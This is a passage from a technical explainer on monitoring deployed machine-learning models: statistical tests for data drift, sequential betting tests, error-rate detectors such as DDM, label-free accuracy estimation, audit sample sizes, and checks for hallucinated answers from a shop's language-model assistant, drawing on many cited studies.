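An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and testing each one separately raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, a change counts as detected only if at least one of the 784 tests gives a p-value below 0.000064, which makes small changes hard to detect. The alternative is to compress each image to a few numbers first and test those.

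Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of doing this on two sets of small images, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They created shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming, removing images of one class, or making adversarial changes. Most shifts came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They tested for shifts at the 5% significance level, using 10 to 10,000 test images, and repeated each comparison on five random splits of the data. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

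| What the test compares | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's softmax outputs | KS for each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS for each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 features from an untrained network | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| The model's predicted class | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old or new | Classifier accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

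The best method used the outputs of the classifier it was monitoring and needed no extra model, so engineers can add such a test to a classifier that is already in use. A theorem had justified the method only for label shift, in which classes become more or less common but the images within each class stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues found that it also worked for many other shifts. It was much weaker when it used only the predicted class instead of the scores.

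Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With 1,000 images, the softmax method detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. It detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one image in ten. All the percentages depend on which artificial shifts the researchers chose, so they do not give the chance of detecting a change in a real hospital or shop.

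Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) confirmed part of this study in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They repeated three of the original methods, but not the softmax method, and got detection rates that differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. In their tests with 1,000 images, KS on raw pixels found none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10, and MMD found 7%. Adversarial changes barely alter the distribution of pixel values but are designed to alter the model's outputs, which helps explain why the softmax method found 83% of such shifts across the two image sets in the original study. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), the original results favour model outputs and the old-or-new classifier over MMD. Its own tests still use outputs and MMD, because neither requires training another model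 for each new batch.

Pullu and colleagues also tried the tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. They divided it into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed reference. Starting partway through, they altered a column of artificial labels and left the other columns unchanged. The column-by-column KS test raised an alarm on every block, altered or not. The table contained columns that behave like identification numbers, with different values in different parts of the table, and one such column is enough to set off the test. The alarms were correct because the data did differ, but they were useless to the operator.

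A fast approximation of MMD did much better once the researchers had set its threshold on unaltered blocks. Under strong drift, it raised an alarm on 80.4% of altered blocks and 3.2% of unaltered ones. The true false alarm rate may be somewhat higher, since some of the blocks used to set the threshold were also used to calculate the rate. When the drift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the test could not reliably tell altered from unaltered blocks.

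### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

Experiments with artificial shifts don't establish what happens when data changes naturally. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adult patients, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier was used to detect 14 findings in each image. In March 2020, COVID-19 made a previously rare pattern of lung damage more common, and patients with other illnesses began to stay away from the hospitals.

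The researchers represented each image by 512 features from a separate network, by the classifier's 14 outputs, or by both, and compared windows with MMD. For the COVID-19 test, they drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both periods forward in time. They lengthened the period when the hospitals took too few images.

The combined method detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Over the same months, the classifier's AUROC hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it. Kore and colleagues conclude that measuring performance is a poor way to detect drift. The same result shows that drift is a poor sign of falling performance, because even a disruption as large as the pandemic had little effect on AUROC.

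The stable AUROC does not show whether the model was any use for COVID-19, because it is an average over the 14 findings, which did not include the disease. The correct answers used to calculate it came from a program that extracted findings from radiologists' reports, and drift could affect that program too. The drift result is also less certain because the researchers tested successive windows without correcting the p-values for the number of tests.

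Kore and colleagues also simulated milder changes by replacing part of the current window with patients from one group, using windows of 4,000 images. The combined method detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the window, but patients over 65 or inpatients had to replace 30%. Young adults were rare, at 6% of patients, but the method was also more sensitive to extra inpatients, who made up 57% of patients, than to extra outpatients, who made up 19%, so rarity alone does not explain the differences. The researchers could not explain them either, and warn that such a monitor may protect some groups of patients better than others.

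Sample size mattered as much as the researchers had feared. With a window of 4,000 images, the test detected the change when images of men replaced 40% of the window. If half the patients had been men before, this would raise their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when images of men replaced half the window. The dataset averages about 4,000 images a month, so this large hospital system would need a month of X-rays to fill the larger window, and a small clinic might need a year.

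### Testing every day

The 5% significance level applies to a single test, but an operator who monitors many features every day runs thousands of tests. If 50 features are independent and none has changed, the chance of no alarms on a given day is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about 92% of days will have at least one false alarm. If the features are strongly correlated, fewer days will have false alarms, but several features will tend to trigger them on the same day.

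With the Bonferroni correction, a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.001, but false alarms still occur on about 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a whole year below 5%, the engineer would have to divide the p-value threshold by 365 as well. For windows of 1,000 cases, the KS threshold rises from 0.061 for one test to 0.087 for 50 features and 0.116 for 50 features over a year, so the smallest detectable change almost doubles.

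Pullu and colleagues point out that tests sharing a reference window are not independent, and neither are tests on overlapping current windows. For example, if the reference window happens to contain unusually many young children, that skews every later comparison. Because of this dependence, the false alarm rate for a series of tests can't be calculated simply from the 5% level.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tried to measure how often common detectors give false alarms in such conditions, using about 30,000 records from the Adult Income dataset, each with 14 features. For each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. PSI with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200.

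This agrees with theory, at least for the smallest batches. When nothing has changed and the reference is large, PSI averages about (number of bins − 1) / (batch size), which is 9/50 = 0.18 for a batch of 50. Chance alone therefore brings each feature's PSI close to the threshold of 0.2, and with 14 features at least one will almost certainly cross it. For batches of 100, however, the theory predicts only about 7 days with alarms, while Singh counted 29. Rare categories may explain the difference, since PSI is very sensitive to bins that are nearly empty.

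The study's other results are less reliable. According to the text, the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS and MMD, but the detailed tables show identical counts with and without it. The paper gives 0.05/14 as 0.007, but the correct value is 0.0036. Without a correction, 14 independent KS tests a day should produce false alarms on about 15 of 30 days, and a single daily test should produce 1.5. Singh reports between 0 and 0.4. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several software libraries partly because the same statistical test may perform differently in each. An engineer should therefore run a detector on unchanged data and count the alarms before trusting its nominal significance level.

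*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) provides stronger evidence about repeated testing, although from a different kind of data. Some companies use one language model to score the answers of another, and Li checked whether such a judge had changed by having it repeatedly re-score answers that people had already rated. A common method is to run a z-test, which compares a recent average with the old one, at the 5% level after every new score. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of 60 streams of scores in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of 60 such streams from a second dataset. The test ran on only about 240 scores in each stream, so a monitor that ran for years would presumably do worse.

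### Tests that allow constant checking

Some statistical tests let an operator check for changes after every case while still limiting false alarms. One family of these tests works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose half of the reference estimates are above 11 years. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, then multiplies it by 1.2 for every new estimate above 11 and by 0.8 for every other estimate. If the share above 11 is still one half, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

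According to a theorem called Ville's inequality, if the average multiplier is at most 1 at every step, whatever has happened before, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit applies to the entire period of monitoring, not to each check. If the share of estimates above 11 rises to 60%, the stake tends to grow by about 2% per case and reaches 20 after roughly 150 cases. To detect a fall as well, the engineer can run a second bet in the opposite direction and wait until either stake reaches 40.

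Li's version adjusts the size of each bet to the data seen so far. It raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams, below the permitted 10%. It detected 97% of each of three kinds of change on the first dataset and between 83% and 100% on the second. Li compared it with the Page–Hinkley test, an older method that accumulates deviations from the average. With its threshold set on separate unchanged streams, the Page–Hinkley test also raised few false alarms, but it detected the subtlest change in only 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other.

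The guarantee can slow detection. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect drift. The guarantee also covers only the period up to the first alarm. After an alarm, the operator chooses a new reference and starts again, and each restart adds a new risk of a false alarm. The operator can keep the total risk within 5% by allowing 2.5% in the first period, 1.25% in the second, and so on. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the same kind of lifetime guarantee for a monitor of a model's stated probabilities, but that monitor needs data on the actual outcomes.

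Betting also doesn't correct an inaccurate reference. If the true share above 11 was 52% from the start but the reference window gave 50% by chance, the average multiplier is slightly above 1, and the theorem no longer applies.

### What an alarm establishes

An alarm is evidence that the two windows come from different distributions, if the test's assumptions hold. Most of the tests assume that the cases in a window are independent. If one school sends 40 children to the clinic on the same day, their ages are similar and the window contains less information than its size suggests, so the test will raise too many false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues left such correlated data as an open problem.

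An alarm is not evidence that the model has become worse. In the earlier example of flats and cottages, the error rate rises from 2.8% to 6% if cottages go from 10% to 50% of the homes, and falls back to 2.8% if they return to 10%. PSI is about 0.88 in both cases, because swapping the old and new shares does not change its value. KS and MMD have the same symmetry, so the size of the statistic does not show whether the error rate rose or fell.

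Rabanser and colleagues found real examples of harmless drift. In one, the reference window held photographs of 100 objects taken from one side, and the current window held photographs of the same objects taken from the other side. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found drift between the training and test sets of the official MNIST data, which people had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this drift was also harmless.

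The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the model is still good. Pullu and colleagues ran tests on 20 artificial data streams in which the inputs kept their distribution while the correct answers changed. Tests on one column at a time found nothing in four of the five families of streams, and they detected the change in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated the data. MMD found the change in all five, but the researchers had included the correct answer as one of the columns, which an operator without ground truth cannot do. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) ranked a detector that used only inputs first of 14 when features abruptly swapped places and close to last when class labels did.

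Kore and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance again when a drift alarm goes off, so that images don't have to be labelled continuously. They add that drift detection is useful even to a hospital that already audits its model. Suppose staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because nine in ten patients are men, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The audit correctly gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix later changes so that nine in ten are women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but an audit with the old quotas still gives 9.2%. A drift test on patients' sex would show staff that the quotas need to change.

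## Detecting a fall in performance, with and without correct answers

A drift test on inputs and outputs cannot show whether the model makes more errors than before. An operator can count the errors if correct answers arrive, even weeks late. Without correct answers, the operator can only estimate accuracy, and every estimate depends on an assumption about how the correct answers relate to the inputs.

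### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks a classifier's running error rate. Let p be the share of the first i labelled cases that the model got wrong. The standard deviation of that share is approximately

s = √(p(1 − p) / i).

The program stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min.

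Suppose the best moment came after 1,000 cases, with an error rate of 10%. Then s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95%, which puts the warning level at 11.9% and the drift level at 12.8%. If the model then gets 20% of cases wrong, the running rate climbs slowly because the 1,000 old cases still count, and DDM declares drift after about 240 new cases. DDM is slower after a longer period of good performance. With 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate before the change, the drift level would be lower, at 10.9%, but DDM would need about 640 new cases to declare drift.

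DDM responds to errors whatever their cause, so it can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. But its threshold of three standard deviations does not guarantee a low false alarm rate, because DDM checks after every case and compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, which may have been low partly by chance.

### A test that ignores harmless shifts

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) designed a test that an operator can check constantly and that should not raise an alarm when a shift does little harm. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

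1. Run the model on a labelled test set from before its release, and calculate an upper confidence bound, U, on the old error rate.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower confidence bound, L, on the average error rate since monitoring began. L has to be valid at every moment at once, and one way to achieve this is with the kind of betting described in the previous section.
3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

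If the true average error rate never exceeds the old rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen limit, such as 5%.

Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 test cases. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a test set of this size put U about 2.5 points above the measured rate, so let U be 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test raises an alarm only when L exceeds 17.5%. If the true error rate is 25% from the start, this takes about 210 labelled cases on average, even with the best possible bets. If the true rate is 16%, the test will almost never raise an alarm, however long it runs, because L normally stays below the true rate. The operator would want to know about this 6-point rise, but the original test set is too small to establish that the rise exceeds 5 points. With ten times as many test cases, the gap between U and the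 measured rate would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.8.

The guarantee holds only if the loss, the number that measures how bad each error is, has a maximum. Scoring each answer as right or wrong meets this condition, but financial losses may not. The cases must also be independent of one another, although their distribution may keep changing. Labels may arrive late or in batches. If some never arrive, the labelled cases must be representative of the rest. For example, if a bank learns outcomes only for the people it lent to, the guarantee doesn't cover the applicants it rejected.

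The average error rate since monitoring began can also be slow to reflect a recent failure. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any test detects a rise in errors. This gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a false alarm risk of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. A risk of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so an operator who wants 10,000 has to set δ at 0.0001.

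In experiments, the test separated harmful from harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits they had blurred, shifted sideways or covered with zigzag lines. With a tolerance of 10 points, only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. A test for input drift would probably have raised an alarm for all three.

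### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, showed that a detector's ranking can depend on the model whose errors it monitors. They ran DDM, ADWIN and CUSUM on the same artificial data stream with three classifiers. ADWIN compares the average error in the older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts, and CUSUM adds up deviations from the expected error. The score in the table, where higher is better, is the average time between false alarms divided by the average time to detect a drift, multiplied by the share of drifts detected.

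| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM was the best of the three with naive Bayes but by far the worst with the Hoeffding tree, which cut its average time between false alarms from about 238,000 cases to 1,400. A published ranking may therefore not hold for an operator's own model.

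For their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues used one simple classifier in nine configurations, so that differences between classifiers would not obscure differences between detectors. They tested ten detectors on 16 data streams and scored them by multiplying the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that were real, and a measure of speed. A detector that finds 80% of drifts, with 75% of its alarms real, and uses 30% of the permitted time scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42. Repeated alarms about the same drift do not count as false.

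No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found drifts most often and was among the fastest, but it raised many false alarms. DDM and the Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. The detectors generally did worse when the drift was gradual. All ran with their default settings, which probably made some of them perform worse than they could have.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested that point by tuning each detector on six real datasets and evaluating it on a seventh. Tuned detectors did significantly better than those with default settings. Of the 14 detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best overall. In Iovine and colleagues' tests, SEED was among the fastest detectors but was prone to false alarms.

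Cerqueira and colleagues needed to know exactly when each drift began, so they shuffled the real data before adding artificial drift. Shuffling removes seasons and runs of similar cases, which often cause false alarms in practice. Both benchmarks also supply the correct answer immediately after each prediction. If a bank learns about a default a year late, even a perfect error detector will be delayed by a year.

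### Same inputs, different accuracy

Suppose a clinic's model predicts flu for every patient who coughs and no flu for everyone else. The clinic sees 1,500 patients a month, and the number who cough rises from 600 last month to 1,050 this month. The table compares last month with this month under two possible explanations for the rise.

| | Cough, flu | Cough, no flu | No cough, flu | No cough, no flu | Wrong predictions |
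|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 400 | 200 | 100 | 800 | 300 (20%) |
| Another clinic is sending its coughing patients | 700 | 350 | 50 | 400 | 400 (27%) |
| Flu is spreading | 1,000 | 50 | 250 | 200 | 300 (20%) |

In both cases 1,050 patients cough and the model predicts flu for all of them, so the inputs and outputs are identical. But the error rate is 27% in one case and 20% in the other. If the extra coughs came from a new cold virus and the number of flu patients had not changed, the model would be wrong about half of all patients.

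Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Without assumptions about the classifier, an operator who knows the full distribution of the old inputs and answers, and of the new inputs, can identify the classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if assumptions about the shift leave just one possible p(y|x) for the new data. In that sense, determining a classifier's accuracy can be as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

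An operator who makes such an assumption can estimate this month's errors. If p(y|x) has not changed, a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before. The operator can then reweight last month's patients to match this month's mix, a method called importance weighting. The share of coughing patients rose from 40% to 70%, so each gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, and the others get 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Last month's errors were 200 coughing patients without flu and 100 flu patients without a cough, so the estimate is 200 × 1.75 + 100 × 0.5 = 400 errors. This estimate is correct if another clinic is sending patients.

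If flu is spreading, more people have it, but the probability of a cough given the diagnosis stays fixed. In the table, it is still 80% for people with flu and 20% for people without it. This is label shift, and it requires weights based on the diagnosis. Flu patients get a weight of 2.5 and the others 0.25, which gives 100 × 2.5 + 200 × 0.25 = 300 errors. Each calculation gives the wrong answer in the other case, and the clinic cannot tell from the coughs alone which one to use. As Garg and colleagues conclude, no single method can work for every kind of shift. The earlier accuracy estimates from logical constraints also depend on assumptions, such as that most of the classifiers do better than chance.

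### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. The average confidence of a calibrated classifier therefore estimates its accuracy. If four cases have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 75%.

This method assumes that the classifier is still calibrated on the new data. In the clinic, a model calibrated on last month's patients would have predicted "flu" with 67% confidence for those with a cough and "no flu" with 89% confidence for the rest. This month its average confidence is 73%, which implies an error rate of 27%. That estimate is right if another clinic is sending patients, wrong if flu is spreading, and far too low if a new cold virus has arrived. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated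 on one set of data are seldom calibrated on a new kind of data.

Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), does not require calibration. It uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases scoring below it equals the model's error rate. Suppose a model was wrong on 100 of 1,000 old cases, and exactly 100 scored below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. Those 100 cases need not be the ones the model got wrong, because only the totals have to match. If 180 of 1,000 new cases score below 0.62, ATC estimates an error rate of 18%.

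ATC works only if the share of inputs below its confidence threshold still matches the error rate on new data. Suppose a classifier that detects fractures is wrong on 5% of ordinary X-rays and 30% of X-rays of hands in plaster casts, but is no less confident about the casts. If casts go from 1% to 20% of images, the error rate rises from about 5% to 10%, but the share of images below the threshold, which is ATC's estimate of the error rate, stays at about 5%. Accuracy was identifiable in principle, since p(y|x) has not changed, but ATC misses the drop because the classifier makes the additional errors with high confidence. Neither method can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because a fixed model then assigns the same confidences as before.

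In Garg and colleagues' tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts included corrupted images and new subgroups within familiar classes. Later tests show that ATC's error depends heavily on the type of shift. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) gradually changed ordinary photographs in seven ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ATC's estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 6.6 points. When they gradually turned handwritten digits upside down, it was off by 48 points.

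### Predicting which cases the model gets wrong

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case the first one handles badly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines such an error estimator with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

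The predicted errors were too inaccurate to use in place of the true ones, so the researchers used labelled data to choose two thresholds, one that defines a large error and one above which a predicted error flags the case. They required at least 80% of flagged cases to have large errors, then chose the thresholds that caught the largest share of large errors.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled cases have large errors, and the estimator flags 90 cases, of which 72 are among those 100. The other 18 flags are wrong. In production, it flags 200 of the next 1,000 cases. If wrong flags are still no more common than 18 in 1,000, at least 182 of the flagged cases have large errors. That is well above the 72 flagged earlier, so the test would raise an alarm once it had enough cases to rule out chance. (Amoukou and colleagues also offer a stricter version that compares the 182 with all 100 large errors,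 but it detects fewer shifts.)

The guarantee against false alarms therefore assumes that wrong flags do not become more common. If the estimator flags blurred X-rays that the main model reads well, a new scanner that produces many of them will set off a false alarm. The guarantee also places no limit on missed failures, because no alarm goes off if large errors become common among cases that the estimator does not flag.

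The researchers created thousands of shifts in four datasets by removing most examples of some group from the main model's training data and then reintroducing that group. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, using predicted errors in place of true ones, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. In both cases, a shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm with true errors. The experiment was also favourable because the researchers describe removing the group only from the main model's training data, so the error estimator could apparently learn from labelled examples of that group.

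They also trained models on US census data from one state to predict income, then applied them to other states and later years. Only 2% of the alarms were false, but the method detected just 48% of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts probably mattered little.

### Following a gradual change and asking for labels

Large changes can be easier to follow in small steps. If two clusters of points, one red and one blue, rotate around a common centre by 2 degrees a day, they swap places after 90 days. Someone who compared only the first and last days would label every point wrongly, but matching each day's points with the previous day's would let them follow the colours.

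Koebler and colleagues use this idea to estimate accuracy. Their program matches each new batch with the one before it by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of points into the other with the least total movement. The program carries the original labels forward through this chain of matches and compares them with the model's predictions. When a new case traces back to old cases that have different labels from one another, the program records its label as uncertain. If the average uncertainty passes a threshold, the program sends the most uncertain half of the batch to people for labeling.

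The method assumes that cases close together in successive batches have similar correct answers. Sudden concept drift breaks this assumption. If the cases stay in the same positions but their correct answers swap overnight, the program matches each case with itself and carries the old, wrong answer forward. Even when the assumption holds, small errors can accumulate, and the upper limit on the total error grows with every step.

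On the rotating digits, the method was off by an average of 10 points without new labels and 7 with them, compared with 48 for ATC. On the photographs, it was off by 5.4 points without new labels and 4.9 with them, compared with 6.6 for ATC. Koebler and colleagues also trained a network to classify American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 as male or female, and followed its accuracy until 2013. Accuracy was stable until 1966 and then fell sharply, probably because men began to wear their hair like women of the 1930s. Only the step-by-step method detected the fall without labels.

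In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) apply an error-rate detector to a stream with few labels. Their system, CDSeer, trains a second model, called the inspector, on recent data. It groups recent cases into clusters, experts label a few cases from each, and the system spreads those labels to similar cases. DDM or a similar detector then monitors how often the main model and the inspector disagree. CDSeer is designed to need expert labels for no more than about 1% of cases, and the experts can plan when to label them.

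Because the inspector learns from new labels, CDSeer can detect concept drift even when the inputs do not change. On internal data from the telecoms company Ericsson, its precision was 57.1% better than that of an earlier method, and it used 99% fewer labels. But if the few labelled cases are unusual for their cluster, the inspector learns mistakes, and the resulting alarm is caused by those mistakes rather than by concept drift.

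### Population change mixed with data faults

A data fault can look like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which users will cancel. If users listen less, more of them are likely to cancel. If a database fault records zero activity for half the users, the model receives similar data, but the users are no more likely to cancel than before.

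The researchers simulated each event and estimated the model's F1 score on the new data in different ways. The table gives the average error of each estimate. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

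Importance weighting assumes that users with the same recorded activity are as likely to cancel as before. This is false after the fault, because many users with a recorded zero are really active. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that the records changed but the users' decisions did not, which is false if users really listen less. When the fault occurred and users also listened less, each method did worse than reporting the old score.

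Leest and colleagues' method reproduces both changes on old data with known answers. The engineer uses system logs to identify the fault, such as a database lookup that failed for half the users, and damages the old records in the same way. The program then reweights the old users to match the new population, using only columns that the fault did not affect. Finally, it runs the model on the altered records and counts the errors.

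The researchers tested this method on 15 datasets with simulated faults. On 12 of them, with missing data, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting, 3.4 for assuming no change and 5.8 for optimal transport. It was usually the best method, but assuming no change was slightly better for predicting the F1 score of a loan default model with missing data.

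The method assumes the engineer has identified the faults, and its estimates were worse when some faults were unknown. It also assumes the unaffected columns capture every important change in the population. In a 12-week example with the music service, the estimate missed a sharp fall in F1 in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled almost doubled. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, and the researchers could not establish its cause. The true answers took 37 days to arrive, so an operator who relied on the estimate would have learned about the fall more than a month late.

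### How many labels an audit needs

When an expert can work out the correct answer on request, as with an X-ray, the operator can label a small random sample instead. This requires no assumption about p(y|x). Suppose the old error rate, p₀, is well established, and the operator wants to detect a rise to p₁. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the sample needs about

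n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

cases.

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Random cases to label |
|---|---|
| 20% | 70 |
| 15% | 250 |
| 12% | 1,500 |
| 11% | 5,700 |

With 250 cases, the operator would expect 25 errors if the error rate were still 10%, and 37 or 38 if it had risen to 15%. An alarm set at 33 errors would go off in about 6% of audits at the 10% rate and 81% at the 15% rate. If the old rate comes from a small sample, the audit needs more labels. Comparing two samples to detect a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 540 cases in each.

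A small audit compares well with many estimates that use no new labels. On Koebler and colleagues' photographs, labelling 40 random images from each batch would have given an average error no larger than ATC's, and labelling 55 would have matched the step-by-step method. Matching Leest and colleagues' average error of 1.7 points would take about 350 labels if the model's accuracy is 80%. Their method is also useful when nobody can supply the answers early, such as when a model predicts whether a customer will cancel next month rather than reading an X-ray that an expert could check today.

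The sample has to be random. If staff label only cases that users complained about or a monitor flagged, the error rate in the sample will probably be higher than the true rate. Weekly audits that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce two or three false alarms a year. An operator can avoid this by feeding the audited cases into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. At 50 labels a week, though, it would take five weeks to collect 250.

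A random audit of all patients can also miss a serious failure in a small group. Suppose the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of patients. The overall rate rises only to 10.5%, and detecting that increase would take about 23,000 random labels. If the hospital samples the group separately, 70 labels are enough.

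## Free-text outputs: checking answers and tracking changes in language models

An operator can compare an estimated bone age with the child's actual age, but an answer in ordinary sentences is harder to check. Suppose a furniture shop's website has an assistant built on a language model, a program that generates text. A customer asks, "How many days do I have to return a sofa?" The shop's returns policy allows 30 days, but the assistant answers, "You have 60 days." That sentence is as fluent as the right answer, and the customer has no reason to doubt it.

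### Likely text and supported text

A language model usually generates an answer by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from its weighted list of candidates, and the weights are probabilities. The probability of a whole answer a₁a₂…aₙ to a question Q is therefore a product:

P(answer | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | Q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

The main stage of training adjusts the model to give a high probability to human-written text. Many shops allow 14, 30 or 60 days for returns, so after "You have" the model might give "30" a probability of 0.5, "14" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.1. It would then promise 60 days to one customer in ten. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenHalDet* that models trained this way are inherently prone to hallucinations, coherent statements that lack factual accuracy or evidence.

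The model learned to produce text that sounds right, so sounding right is weak evidence that an answer is correct. A customer who knows only how shops usually work would find sixty days plausible, but an employee with the policy open would not.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, distinguish faithfulness (whether a source supports a statement) from factuality (whether the statement is true). For example, if the assistant correctly adds that the shop opens on Sundays, but the policy doesn't mention opening hours, the statement is true but not faithful to the policy.

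### Three checks on one answer

A format and rule check needs no understanding of the text. The shop's engineer decides what every acceptable answer must contain, such as one whole number of days between 1 and 365, and writes a program that finds the number and tests it. If the answer fails, the assistant tries again or passes the question to an employee. A rule about permitted characters could also detect a technical fault like the one at a provider mentioned in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which inserted stray non-ASCII characters (those outside the basic English set) into outputs.

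The second check compares repeated answers:

1. Ask the model the same question several more times, with random choice of tokens switched on.
2. Group the new answers by meaning, so that "30 days" and "a month, or 30 days" count as the same answer.
3. Flag the original answer if few of the new ones agree with it, or if the new answers disagree among themselves.

One measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If five new answers are 30, 30, 30, 14 and 60 days, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. If all five answers are the same, the entropy is zero.

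The third check compares the answer with a source document. A program splits the answer into separate claims and finds the relevant passage for each. A second model then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If the answer is "You have 30 days, and we collect the sofa free of charge," the policy supports the first claim but doesn't cover the second, so the program flags the second. Belikova and Rykov point out that the score depends on how the program splits the answer. Here the share of supported claims is one in two, but it would be two in three if the program also counted "you can return the sofa" as a claim.

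| Check | Wrong answer it catches | Wrong answer it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and rules | "You have 3,000 days" | "You have 60 days" |
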